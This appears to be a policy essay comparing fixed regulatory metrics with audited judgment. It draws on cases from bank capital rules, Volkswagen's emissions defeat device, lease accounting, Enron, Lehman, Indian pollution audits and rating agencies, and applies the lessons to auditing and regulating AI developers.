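Firms can game a rule that contains a simple boundary without seeing a complicated model. Under Basel I, regulators calculating a bank's capital requirement counted a promise to lend to a company for more than a year as half a loan, and ignored promises of a year or less. A two-year credit line of €100 million therefore required €4 million of capital, while a 364-day line of the same size required none. So banks wrote 364-day lines, which they could renew each year.

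*Securitization without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) shows how banks used short-term promises on a much larger scale. Banks set up separate companies, called conduits, that sold short-term debt to buy long-term assets such as mortgage securities. The banks promised to repay investors if a conduit could not renew its debt. Because they structured these guarantees as short-term liquidity support, they needed far less capital than if they had held the assets themselves.

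By 2007 the conduits held about $1.3 trillion of assets. When investors stopped renewing the debt that summer, the banks, not the investors, bore most of the losses. Spain and Portugal had required the same capital whether an asset was in a conduit or on the bank's books, and their banks did not set up such conduits. This suggests that saving capital was a major reason banks elsewhere set them up, though differences between countries' banking systems could also have played a part.

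The one-year boundary was easy to check, and the banks that used it were obeying the rule. Numerical thresholds in accounting create the same temptation to stay just on the favorable side. To remove that temptation, an authority has to redraw the boundary or make the requirement rise gradually, so that a single day makes little difference.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Car emissions provide a clearer measure of gaming because researchers can compare official test results with emissions on the road. For years, European regulators measured a new car's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory test of about 20 minutes, with a fixed pattern of speeds. In its series *From Laboratory to Road*, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with drivers' fuel use. It found that real emissions were about 9% above the official figure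 for new cars in 2001 and about 42% above it in 2015.

Over the same period, the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120. Adjusting both figures for the gap gives roughly 185 and 170. Official emissions therefore fell by 29%, but emissions on the road fell by only about 8%. Much of the difference came from legal choices, such as testing cars with favourable tyres and at favourable temperatures. Some came from equipment the test left switched off, such as air conditioning.

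Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and fully reduced nitrogen oxides only during the test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within it. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company admitted that the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

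European regulators began introducing a more realistic laboratory test in 2017, along with a road test for nitrogen oxides. Fuel-meter data from cars registered in 2021 show that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide than their new official figures, roughly half the earlier gap. Plug-in hybrids, however, emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because the test assumed that drivers would use electric power much more than they did.

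### What the fixed tests did well

Fixed tests make it easier to compare firms. In 2009 investors could compare 19 banks because all of them had been tested against the same hypothetical recession. Barr says that bank shares recovered after the results came out and that the cost of insuring large banks' debt returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. The government's promise of capital also contributed to the recovery. The West Virginia researchers could tell that Volkswagen's results were unusual because the BMW had to meet the same limit and largely did.

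A fixed test also makes decisions easier to enforce. Each bank that fell short in 2009 knew how much capital it had to raise and by when. By contrast, the European Central Bank's review of banks' own models took about five years.

Finally, a fixed test can produce a breach that is clear enough to punish. A bank can defend a low estimate of default risk as an honest judgment. Volkswagen had no comparable defence once investigators found software that detected the test. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. But a clear rule also protects firms that comply with it, including carmakers that used only the legal loopholes in Europe's carbon dioxide test.

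## Do rules or principles make accounts more honest?

Neither rules nor principles reliably make accounts more honest. Companies can write contracts to fall just on the favorable side of a numerical rule, and they can bias their estimates under a looser standard. Most of the research finds somewhat better accounts under looser standards, but the improvement is smaller when a company has a strong reason to make its results look good. In lease accounting, the biggest change came when standard-setters made less depend on how a lease was classified.

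### A lease worth 89% of a machine

A company that needs a machine can lease it or borrow money to buy it. If it borrows, the debt appears on its balance sheet, the statement of what it owns and owes. A long lease can commit the company to very similar payments. In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards, decided that a lease should count as a purchase financed by debt if it transferred substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership.

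That was a principle, but the FASB attached four tests to it. A lease went on the balance sheet if it transferred ownership, included an option to buy at a bargain price, lasted at least 75% of the asset's useful life, or required payments worth at least 90% of the asset's value. Any other lease was an "operating lease", which the company disclosed only in the notes to its accounts.

Suppose a machine costs $10 million and lasts ten years. A company leases it for seven years, or 70% of its life, and pays rent at the end of each year. Later payments are worth less today, so the company discounts them at its borrowing rate, say 8%. If the yearly rent is R, the payments are worth

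R × (1 − 1.08^−7) / 0.08 = 5.206 × R

Before the lease, the company has $20 million of assets and $10 million of debt.

| | Rent of $1.73 million | Rent of $1.72 million |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the payments | $9.01 million | $8.95 million |
| Share of the machine's value | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Debt added to the balance sheet | $9.01 million | None |
| Reported debt as a share of assets | 66% | 50% |

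Cutting the rent by $10,000 a year, less than 1%, keeps $9 million of debt off the balance sheet. The company could also leave the rent alone and change the estimates, since even a numerical test depends on someone's judgment of the inputs. At a discount rate of 9%, the payments at the higher rent are worth only 87% of the machine's value. And if the machine will last nine years, the lease covers 78% of its life and crosses the 75% line, so the company has a reason to insist that it will last ten.

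Companies did write leases this way. *How Leases Play A Shadowy Role In Accounting* (Weil, 2004) describes how the railway company Union Pacific built a $260 million headquarters in Omaha. Under its first lease, Union Pacific guaranteed 89.9% of the construction costs, and the building stayed off its balance sheet. Sun Microsystems' finance division advertised leasing as a way to keep equipment off the balance sheet. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American companies' financial reporting, found more broadly that lease terms clustered at points that "approach, but do not cross" the lines (SEC, 2005). At the time, American public companies had committed to roughly $1.25 trillion of future payments under operating leases, more than 25 times as much as under the leases they recorded as debt.

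Readers could find the lease payments in the notes. *Hidden Leverage in Nonfinancial Corporations* (Kallen, 2026) reviews evidence that large banks and credit rating agencies treated operating leases as debt, while other investors did not fully do so. Companies also have ordinary reasons to lease. The drugstore chain Walgreen showed no debt but owed $19.3 billion in lease payments over 25 years, and its executives told Weil that they did not design leases around the accounting.

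### What the new lease standards changed

The FASB's replacement standard, ASC 842, took effect for public companies in 2019, as did its international counterpart, IFRS 16. Under both, a company records nearly every lease longer than 12 months as a debt, along with an asset for the right to use the property. At either rent, the lease in the example would now add about $9 million of debt.

ASC 842 still distinguishes two kinds of lease, but for the company using the asset, the distinction mainly affects when it reports the expense. IFRS 16 has a single treatment for that company's leases and exempts items of low value.

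The standard-setters therefore removed most of the reward for staying below the threshold. Replacing the percentages with a principle might have achieved much less. *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) studied companies in Australia and Britain when those countries moved from domestic to international standards, and included one test on Canada. Neither dropping the numerical tests nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the number of leases they put on the balance sheet. Accountants who have used a 90% test for years may well keep applying it after it is removed from the standards.

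The new standards still leave room for judgment. A company has to count a renewal period if it is "reasonably certain" to renew. For a five-year lease at $1 million a year, with an option to renew for five more, the debt at 8% is $4.0 million if the company does not expect to renew and $6.7 million if it does. Kallen also cites a study showing that after the FASB announced the change in 2016, companies moved from long leases towards shorter ones, which create a smaller recorded debt.

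Kallen compared companies whose balance sheets changed sharply under ASC 842 with other companies. Afterwards, the affected companies cut capital spending by about 25% and research spending by about 14%, and their chance of losing a chief executive or finance chief in a given year rose by 3.4 percentage points. Moving the same debt from the notes to the balance sheet should have changed little if everyone had already read the notes. The investment figures are the weakest part of this evidence, because the two groups' investment was already moving differently between 2011 and 2014. The later years also include the pandemic.

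### Enron and Lehman

In both of these famous cases the company used a numerical line, but it also did something the line did not permit.

Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, moved debts into separate companies called special-purpose entities. American rules allowed a sponsor to leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor supplied equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets and really stood to lose it. A sponsor could therefore legally leave out an entity that had borrowed the other 97%, even if investors learned little from its accounts as a result.

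One of Enron's entities, Chewco, failed even this test. It needed about $11.5 million of outside equity for a $383 million deal, but $6.6 million of that was backed by cash set aside as security, so the outside equity at risk was only a little over 1% of the deal. In November 2001, Enron corrected its accounts to include Chewco and a related partnership, which added more than $600 million to its reported debt for 2000. A higher required percentage would not have stopped a company prepared to break the existing rule, although it would have made legal entities of this kind more expensive.

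The investment bank Lehman Brothers, which failed in 2008, used a transaction called Repo 105. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and promises to buy them back. Accountants normally treat this as a loan. But the American standard let a bank record a sale if it received too little cash to buy replacement securities, and guidance suggested that cash of about 98% of the securities' value was enough to make the deal a loan. Lehman took $100 of cash for every $105 of securities, or about 95% of their value, and recorded sales. It used the cash to pay down other debts just before the end of a quarter, then borrowed again to buy the securities back. In mid-2008 this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet and cut its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1.

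Whether Lehman's accounting complied with the standard is disputed. The bankruptcy court's examiner concluded in 2010 that there was enough evidence to support legal claims whether or not it did, because Lehman had told investors it treated repos as loans and had not disclosed the ones it treated as sales. The FASB removed the cash test in 2011.

Nonfinancial companies also temporarily lower their debt for reporting dates. According to Kallen, since 2005 they have owed about 10% less commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, at the end of a quarter than during it. About 12% of companies show signs of borrowing substantial amounts and repaying them before the reporting date. Companies that had to add leases to their balance sheets under ASC 842 then did less of this, which suggests that closing one loophole doesn't necessarily lead companies to hide debt through another.

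### What auditors and executives do

Lease accounting shows how companies exploit a precise rule, but not whether they would behave better under a vague one. *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports a survey of 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, that is, to steer reported profit towards a figure it wanted.

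Managers were more likely to structure a transaction to fit the standard when the standard was precise, as with the 89% lease, and more likely to leave the transaction alone and rely on a favourable judgment when it was imprecise, for example about how many customers would fail to pay. Auditors were also less likely to correct these two kinds of attempt than others. An auditor has little ground to reject a contract that satisfies the rule, and an optimistic estimate is hard to prove wrong.

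The survey covers only attempts that auditors at one firm noticed and remembered, so it can't show which kind of standard leads to more manipulation overall. An experiment is better for that because researchers can change the standard and hold everything else constant.

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments in which financial executives decided how to report a lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Executives using the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, and they also agreed with each other more. Their greater agreement is surprising, since the usual argument for numerical rules is that they make companies' accounts consistent.

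A strong audit committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. Perhaps executives who can't point to a number already expect to have to defend their decision. This was only an experiment, though, so the executives' pay and their company's survival did not depend on their answers.

Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and varied both the type of standard and the auditor's outlook. Switching from rules to principles reduced aggressive reporting when the auditor focused on the substance of a deal, but not when the auditor went by the rules or wanted to please the client. The audit that Illinois requires of AI developers seems mostly to involve going by the rules, so a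 duty to run "adequate" tests might change little if the same kind of auditor checked compliance.

### What companies' accounts show

Studies of real accounts have the opposite weakness. The incentives are genuine, but companies differ in many ways besides the standards they follow.

*Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes* (Folsom et al., 2017) measured how much each American company's accounts relied on principles-based standards in each year. When accounts relied on them more, earnings were on average more informative to investors, more persistent from year to year and more closely linked to future cash flows. But managers also used the extra discretion to manage earnings when the company was near bankruptcy, issuing shares or growing fast, or when its profit was close to a prominent benchmark.

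This resembles the evidence from banks, which understated their risks most when they were short of capital. In both cases, discretion gave outsiders useful information until the company badly needed a particular answer. An AI developer is probably in that position shortly before a major release, when its safety test results matter most.

Audits show a similar pattern. *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes* (Cho and Krishnan, 2023) found that companies with more principles-based accounts had lower audit risk and paid lower audit fees, except where they had greater incentives to manage earnings. The lower fees suggest that vague standards don't always make auditors' work harder.

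The number of lawsuits alone cannot show whether rules make accounts more honest. *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation* (Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler, 2012) found that shareholders were less likely to bring class actions where the standards were rules-based, but that the type of standard made no difference to how the cases ended. Fewer lawsuits could mean that companies made fewer serious errors under rules, or that a company can defend misleading accounts more easily if it followed a detailed rule.

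Judgment does not always attract lawsuits, either. "Fair value" standards require companies to estimate what an asset would sell for, sometimes without a market price. Yet Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues found in *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation* that these standards carry relatively little litigation risk. That risk may depend more on the kind of judgment, and how well outsiders can check it, than on how much judgment a standard requires.

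### The SEC's middle position

After Enron, Congress asked the SEC to study whether the United States should adopt principles-based accounting. In 2003 the SEC's staff rejected both standards built on rules alone and standards built on principles alone. They said that numerical thresholds show companies how to avoid a standard's purpose, while principles alone give too little guidance for companies to apply them consistently or for regulators to enforce them.

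They recommended "objectives-oriented" standards. Such a standard states its purpose, defines which transactions it covers and gives enough guidance for an accountant to apply it. It has few exceptions and no percentage tests. Managers are responsible for reporting the substance of a transaction as the standard defines it, and auditors are responsible for checking that they did. A company may not depart from the standard because it thinks its own method would give a truer picture.

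The staff's main example was the accounting for mergers. Under the old standard, a company that met 12 criteria could use the "pooling" method, which added the two companies' books together. One criterion was acquiring at least 90% of the other company's shares. A company that missed any of the criteria had to use the "purchase" method and record what it had paid.

Suppose a company pays $1,000 in shares for a business whose books show net assets of $400 and a yearly profit of $300. Under pooling, the business adds $300 a year to the buyer's reported profit. Under purchase, the buyer has to account for the extra $600 it paid. If it charges that against profit over six years, at $100 a year, the business adds only $200 a year, though it earns the same cash. Companies spent considerable sums to qualify for pooling, and they asked questions about the criteria that led to still more guidance.

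The FASB abolished pooling in 2001, and the SEC's staff held up the new standard as a model. But the improvement, as with leases, came largely from removing the more flattering option, which made the rule stricter and gave companies less choice. The staff also acknowledged that nobody could test their approach directly before it was adopted. The approach is hard to dispute because they define an objectives-oriented standard as one that contains the right amount of detail.

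### Why principles drift back into rules

Even a well-drafted principle tends to acquire numerical thresholds. Suppose a standard tells companies to record a lease if it transfers "substantially all" of an asset's value. A finance director asks whether 88% counts. The auditor does not want a regulator or court to second-guess the answer later, so the auditor's firm adopts a figure for all its clients or asks the standard-setter for one. Other firms copy the figure so they can treat their clients the same way. Soon 90% becomes the accepted threshold, and a company writes a lease at 89% to avoid recording it.

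By 2003 the American guidance on leases had grown to 16 FASB statements and interpretations, nine technical bulletins and more than 30 rulings from a task force on new issues. The guidance on derivatives ran to over 800 pages. The SEC's staff traced much of this to exceptions. Each exception needs a boundary, and companies close to the boundary raise questions about it. The staff accepted that someone will always supply guidance, and thought the decision was who should do it and when.

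Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2016), in *Explaining Rules‐Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP*, tested five explanations for why some American accounting standards have more rules than others. Litigation risk and complexity were most consistently linked to rules. There was less evidence that standards gained rules because they covered frequent transactions, which is the reason Kaplow gives for writing them. So accounting rules may owe more to the wish for legal protection and the difficulty of the subject than to any saving from settling common questions in advance. Donelson and colleagues warn that their findings are descriptive, because market and political forces shape the standards and because it is hard to separate how rule-based a standard is from how complex the standard and its transactions are.

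Companies also defend the accounting options they already have. Lynn Turner, a former SEC chief accountant, said in Accounting Today's *SEC weighs in for principles* that nine in ten people claim to favour principles until someone asks them to give up one of the two usual ways of valuing inventory.

The FASB's own reforms show how hard it is to move away from numerical tests. When it replaced the 3% test after Enron, it told companies to judge whether an entity had enough equity to support itself, but added a presumption that less than 10% was not enough. ASC 842 likewise replaced the 75% and 90% tests with "major part" and "substantially all", according to the accounting firm EY's guide. Yet according to Deloitte's *Differences Between ASC 842 and Previous Guidance Under ASC 840*, the FASB has said that companies may still use the old percentages when they apply the new wording. A company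 can therefore still write a lease at 89% to stay below the 90% threshold, but the debt now goes on the balance sheet anyway.

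## Who is easier to capture: those who set the metric or those who audit it?

Auditors are easier to capture, at least when the company they audit chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with polluting factories in India, where changing how auditors were hired and checked removed most of the false reports. Companies also capture the people who write fixed metrics. They have to do more of their lobbying in public to achieve this, but if they succeed, the rule becomes weaker for every company.

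### How companies gain influence

A company that wants a favorable fixed metric has to influence the authority that writes it. It can lobby officials directly or ask politicians to pressure them. Sometimes answering officials' questions is enough, because officials who don't understand a technology turn to the people who build it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators.

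Under audited judgment, a company only has to influence its own auditor. If the auditor wants its contract renewed, the company may not need to apply any pressure.

Both regulators and auditors may go easy on a company they would like to work for, but the evidence is mixed. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers how good they were.

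Compliance costs can also favour large companies under either design, as when only the biggest German banks could afford their own risk models. A large AI developer might therefore welcome a test that its smaller rivals could not afford. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that this is the usual strategy, since big technology firms have more often exploited existing rules than sought new ones to keep rivals out. It also points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, healthcare providers and others, who could try to capture an AI regulator.

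### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

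Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, but the court had added safeguards. Each audit team needed members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but that taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost a typical textile factory's auditor about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

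Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
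- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of these factories without warning, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, but the backchecks found that only 41% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the backcheck readings fell in that range.

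Readings could also cluster below a limit because factories clean up just enough to comply, or because the industry has persuaded the regulator to set the limit where factories can narrowly meet it. In either case, the backchecks would have shown the same cluster. Instead, they showed real emissions spread widely on both sides of the limit, which means the auditors were inventing numbers. Factories that could buy a passing report did not need to weaken the standard.

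| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of reported over actual compliance, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |
| Reduction in false reports of compliance | – | About 80% |
| Average pollution six months after the last audit, compared with the old system | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

About 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year, which could distort the comparison. Correcting for this reduces the effect on false reports from 23 percentage points to 19, which is still large. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at factories under the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

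The effect on pollution is less certain. Factories under the new rules polluted less on average, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

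The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. So honest audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Auditors also became more accurate at factories under the old system when one of their factories had recently been backchecked, so fear of a backcheck may have helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing readings.

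The experiment lasted only two years, and the paper warns that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors too. It estimates, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and factories pay a fixed price. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment. But they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits that the company itself assigns.

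The main limitation of the Gujarat evidence for AI is that the auditors there were checking compliance with a fixed number, so a second team could measure the same chimney and check their reading. An opinion on whether a developer's tests are hard enough is more difficult to check, although a second auditor could rerun some of the tests or independently review the same evidence. Corruption may therefore be a bigger problem in AI auditing than it was in Gujarat, because a generous opinion is easier to get away with than a false measurement.

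### Auditors with reputations to lose

Gujarat's auditors were small firms selling cheap reports. A large, well-known firm has more to lose from a scandal, which might keep it honest even if the companies it audits pay it.

Credit rating agencies are a good test. Investors once paid for their ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose, most of all for bonds likely to bring in larger fees, and the difference between the agencies disappeared.

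This was not a randomised experiment, and other things may have changed at Standard & Poor's in 1974. But later research suggests the same conclusion. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of ratings from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Regulators had written ratings into their capital rules, so a private agency's opinion could work as an official pass mark. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for Congress, found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. It later downgraded 83% of them. Poor models and falling house prices contributed to these failures, so the fees that issuers paid the agencies don't explain them all.

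In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board choose which agency would rate each new complex security. The plan resembled the assignment of auditors in Gujarat, although the board would not have had to choose at random. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final law. The SEC never adopted the plan, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

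The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, also had a reputation to protect. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Together, these fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but they mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account. In February 2001, senior partners discussed dropping Enron because of its risky accounting. They kept it, and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an internal expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and a month after the meeting, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off the account.

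A Texas jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 for destroying Enron documents, and the firm collapsed. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, little of the firm was left.

Andersen may not have been unusual. Eisenberg and Macey (2004), in *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, found that its large clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than the large clients of other big accounting firms. Enron could have been an exception at Andersen, or the other firms could have had similar problems without a collapse on the same scale. In either case, Andersen's reputation did not outweigh the local partners' interest in keeping a client.

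### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the audit firms. It reviews some of each firm's audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for others. A levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so audit firms neither choose nor pay their inspectors. These inspections resemble Gujarat's backchecks, but the auditors are not randomly assigned or centrally paid as they were in Gujarat. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

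Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that block inspectors may differ in other ways, but *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found supporting evidence. Investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspection regime began, which suggests that they trusted the reported earnings more.

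Inspectors can be captured too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG employees reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

### Northern Rock and the limits of principles

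If private auditors depend on their clients, a government could judge companies' practices itself. Public officials don't need repeat business, but they can still be lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors rated the same American banks, which they examine in turn on a fixed schedule, using the same rating system. Federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. The study attributes the difference mainly to state officials' concern for the local economy and partly to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

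Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is the best-known example of supervision by principles. It had a large rulebook, but from the mid-2000s it relied more on 11 broad principles, such as the duty to act with "due skill, care and diligence", and expected a bank's managers to work out what these required.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, relied heavily on short-term borrowing in financial markets and could not renew it when the markets froze in August 2007. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank since 1866. The government nationalised Northern Rock the following February.

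The FSA's own review, published in March 2008, found that the officials supervising Northern Rock had changed frequently and had done too little financial analysis. After a full assessment in 2006, they had given the bank no list of problems to correct and had extended the time until the next full assessment to three years. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's internal models for calculating capital. Northern Rock expected its capital requirement to fall and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend weeks before the crisis began.

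This looks like deference. A principle makes deference easier because an official who does nothing is not obviously failing to enforce anything. But the principles were only part of the problem. The FSA also had too few people on the case and was under political pressure. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting" to business.

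Northern Rock also met its numerical capital requirement, so the fixed metric in place did not reveal the danger. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed a published test just before they failed. Canada's supervisor also described its approach as based on principles, and none of its banks failed, but Canada had a firm cap on how much banks could borrow relative to their capital. After the crisis, international regulators added a numerical rule for the risk that had brought down Northern Rock, requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress.

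### The fight over stock options

The accounting for stock options shows how an industry can capture a fixed rule. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price set today. Suppose a company granted options on one million shares at the current share price of $50, and a standard valuation model valued each option at $15. An American rule from 1972 counted only the difference between the share price and the employee's purchase price on the day of the grant. That difference was zero, so the company could give its staff options worth $15 million without reducing its reported profit.

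In June 1993 the FASB proposed that companies deduct the full value of stock options. Technology companies, which relied heavily on options, fought the proposal, and employees rallied against it in San Jose. The six largest accounting firms sided with their clients. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge the FASB to drop the idea. Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a law that would have ended much of the FASB's independence by requiring the SEC to approve every new accounting standard.

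The FASB backed down that December. Its final standard let companies keep the old method if they disclosed the options' value in the notes to their accounts, and nearly all kept it. Arthur Levitt, who then chaired the SEC and had encouraged the retreat, later called it his biggest mistake in the job. Opinion shifted after Enron, and in December 2004 the FASB made companies deduct that value from their earnings. The House of Representatives had voted to block most of the change, but the Senate did not act.

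So companies kept a misleading rule in place for 11 years after the standard-setter first tried to fix it. Because the rule applied to every listed company in the country, it did much broader damage than a single lenient auditor would. But the companies had to campaign openly, the Senate's vote was on record, and anyone reading the notes could see what the rule left out. In Gujarat, nobody could tell which audit reports were false until a second team took its own measurements.

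### Influence over AI rules

Research on capture in AI policy has mostly measured who takes part and what they submit, which is easier than measuring whether they changed the result. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Universities, campaign groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. These findings contrast with earlier researchers' warnings that businesses could overwhelm officials with technical information.

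Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone. But a company's most valuable evidence may be unpublished test results, which a count of citations would miss. Companies can also lobby privately, use the media and testify to Congress. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so some of the industry's detailed arguments may reach officials through them. When businesses cited research by their own staff, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

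Older research on other industries is mixed on how much comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses disproportionately influenced final rules, but also a study of 854 rules in which agencies usually cited comments without changing the binding text.

Technical standards offer a more direct route to capture, because committee members write the test. The EU relies on private standards bodies to turn parts of its AI Act into detailed requirements. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that companies are writing the rules for their own products. The group found that 55% of the main committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025).

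A majority of seats gives the industry an opportunity to weaken standards, but it doesn't show that any were weakened. The group has also accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. One remedy is for the European Commission to write some specifications itself through a more open process, as academics propose in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

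### Who will audit the AI companies?

AI auditors are likely to face the pressures that Andersen did, with fewer competitors and more tempting job offers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have both the technical and governance skills auditing requires, and that AI companies often hire those who do. The institute, AVERI, was founded by Miles Brundage and promotes auditing standards but does not carry out audits. Its funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of frontier developers, but no executives. Brundage hopes to ease the shortage by building teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities.

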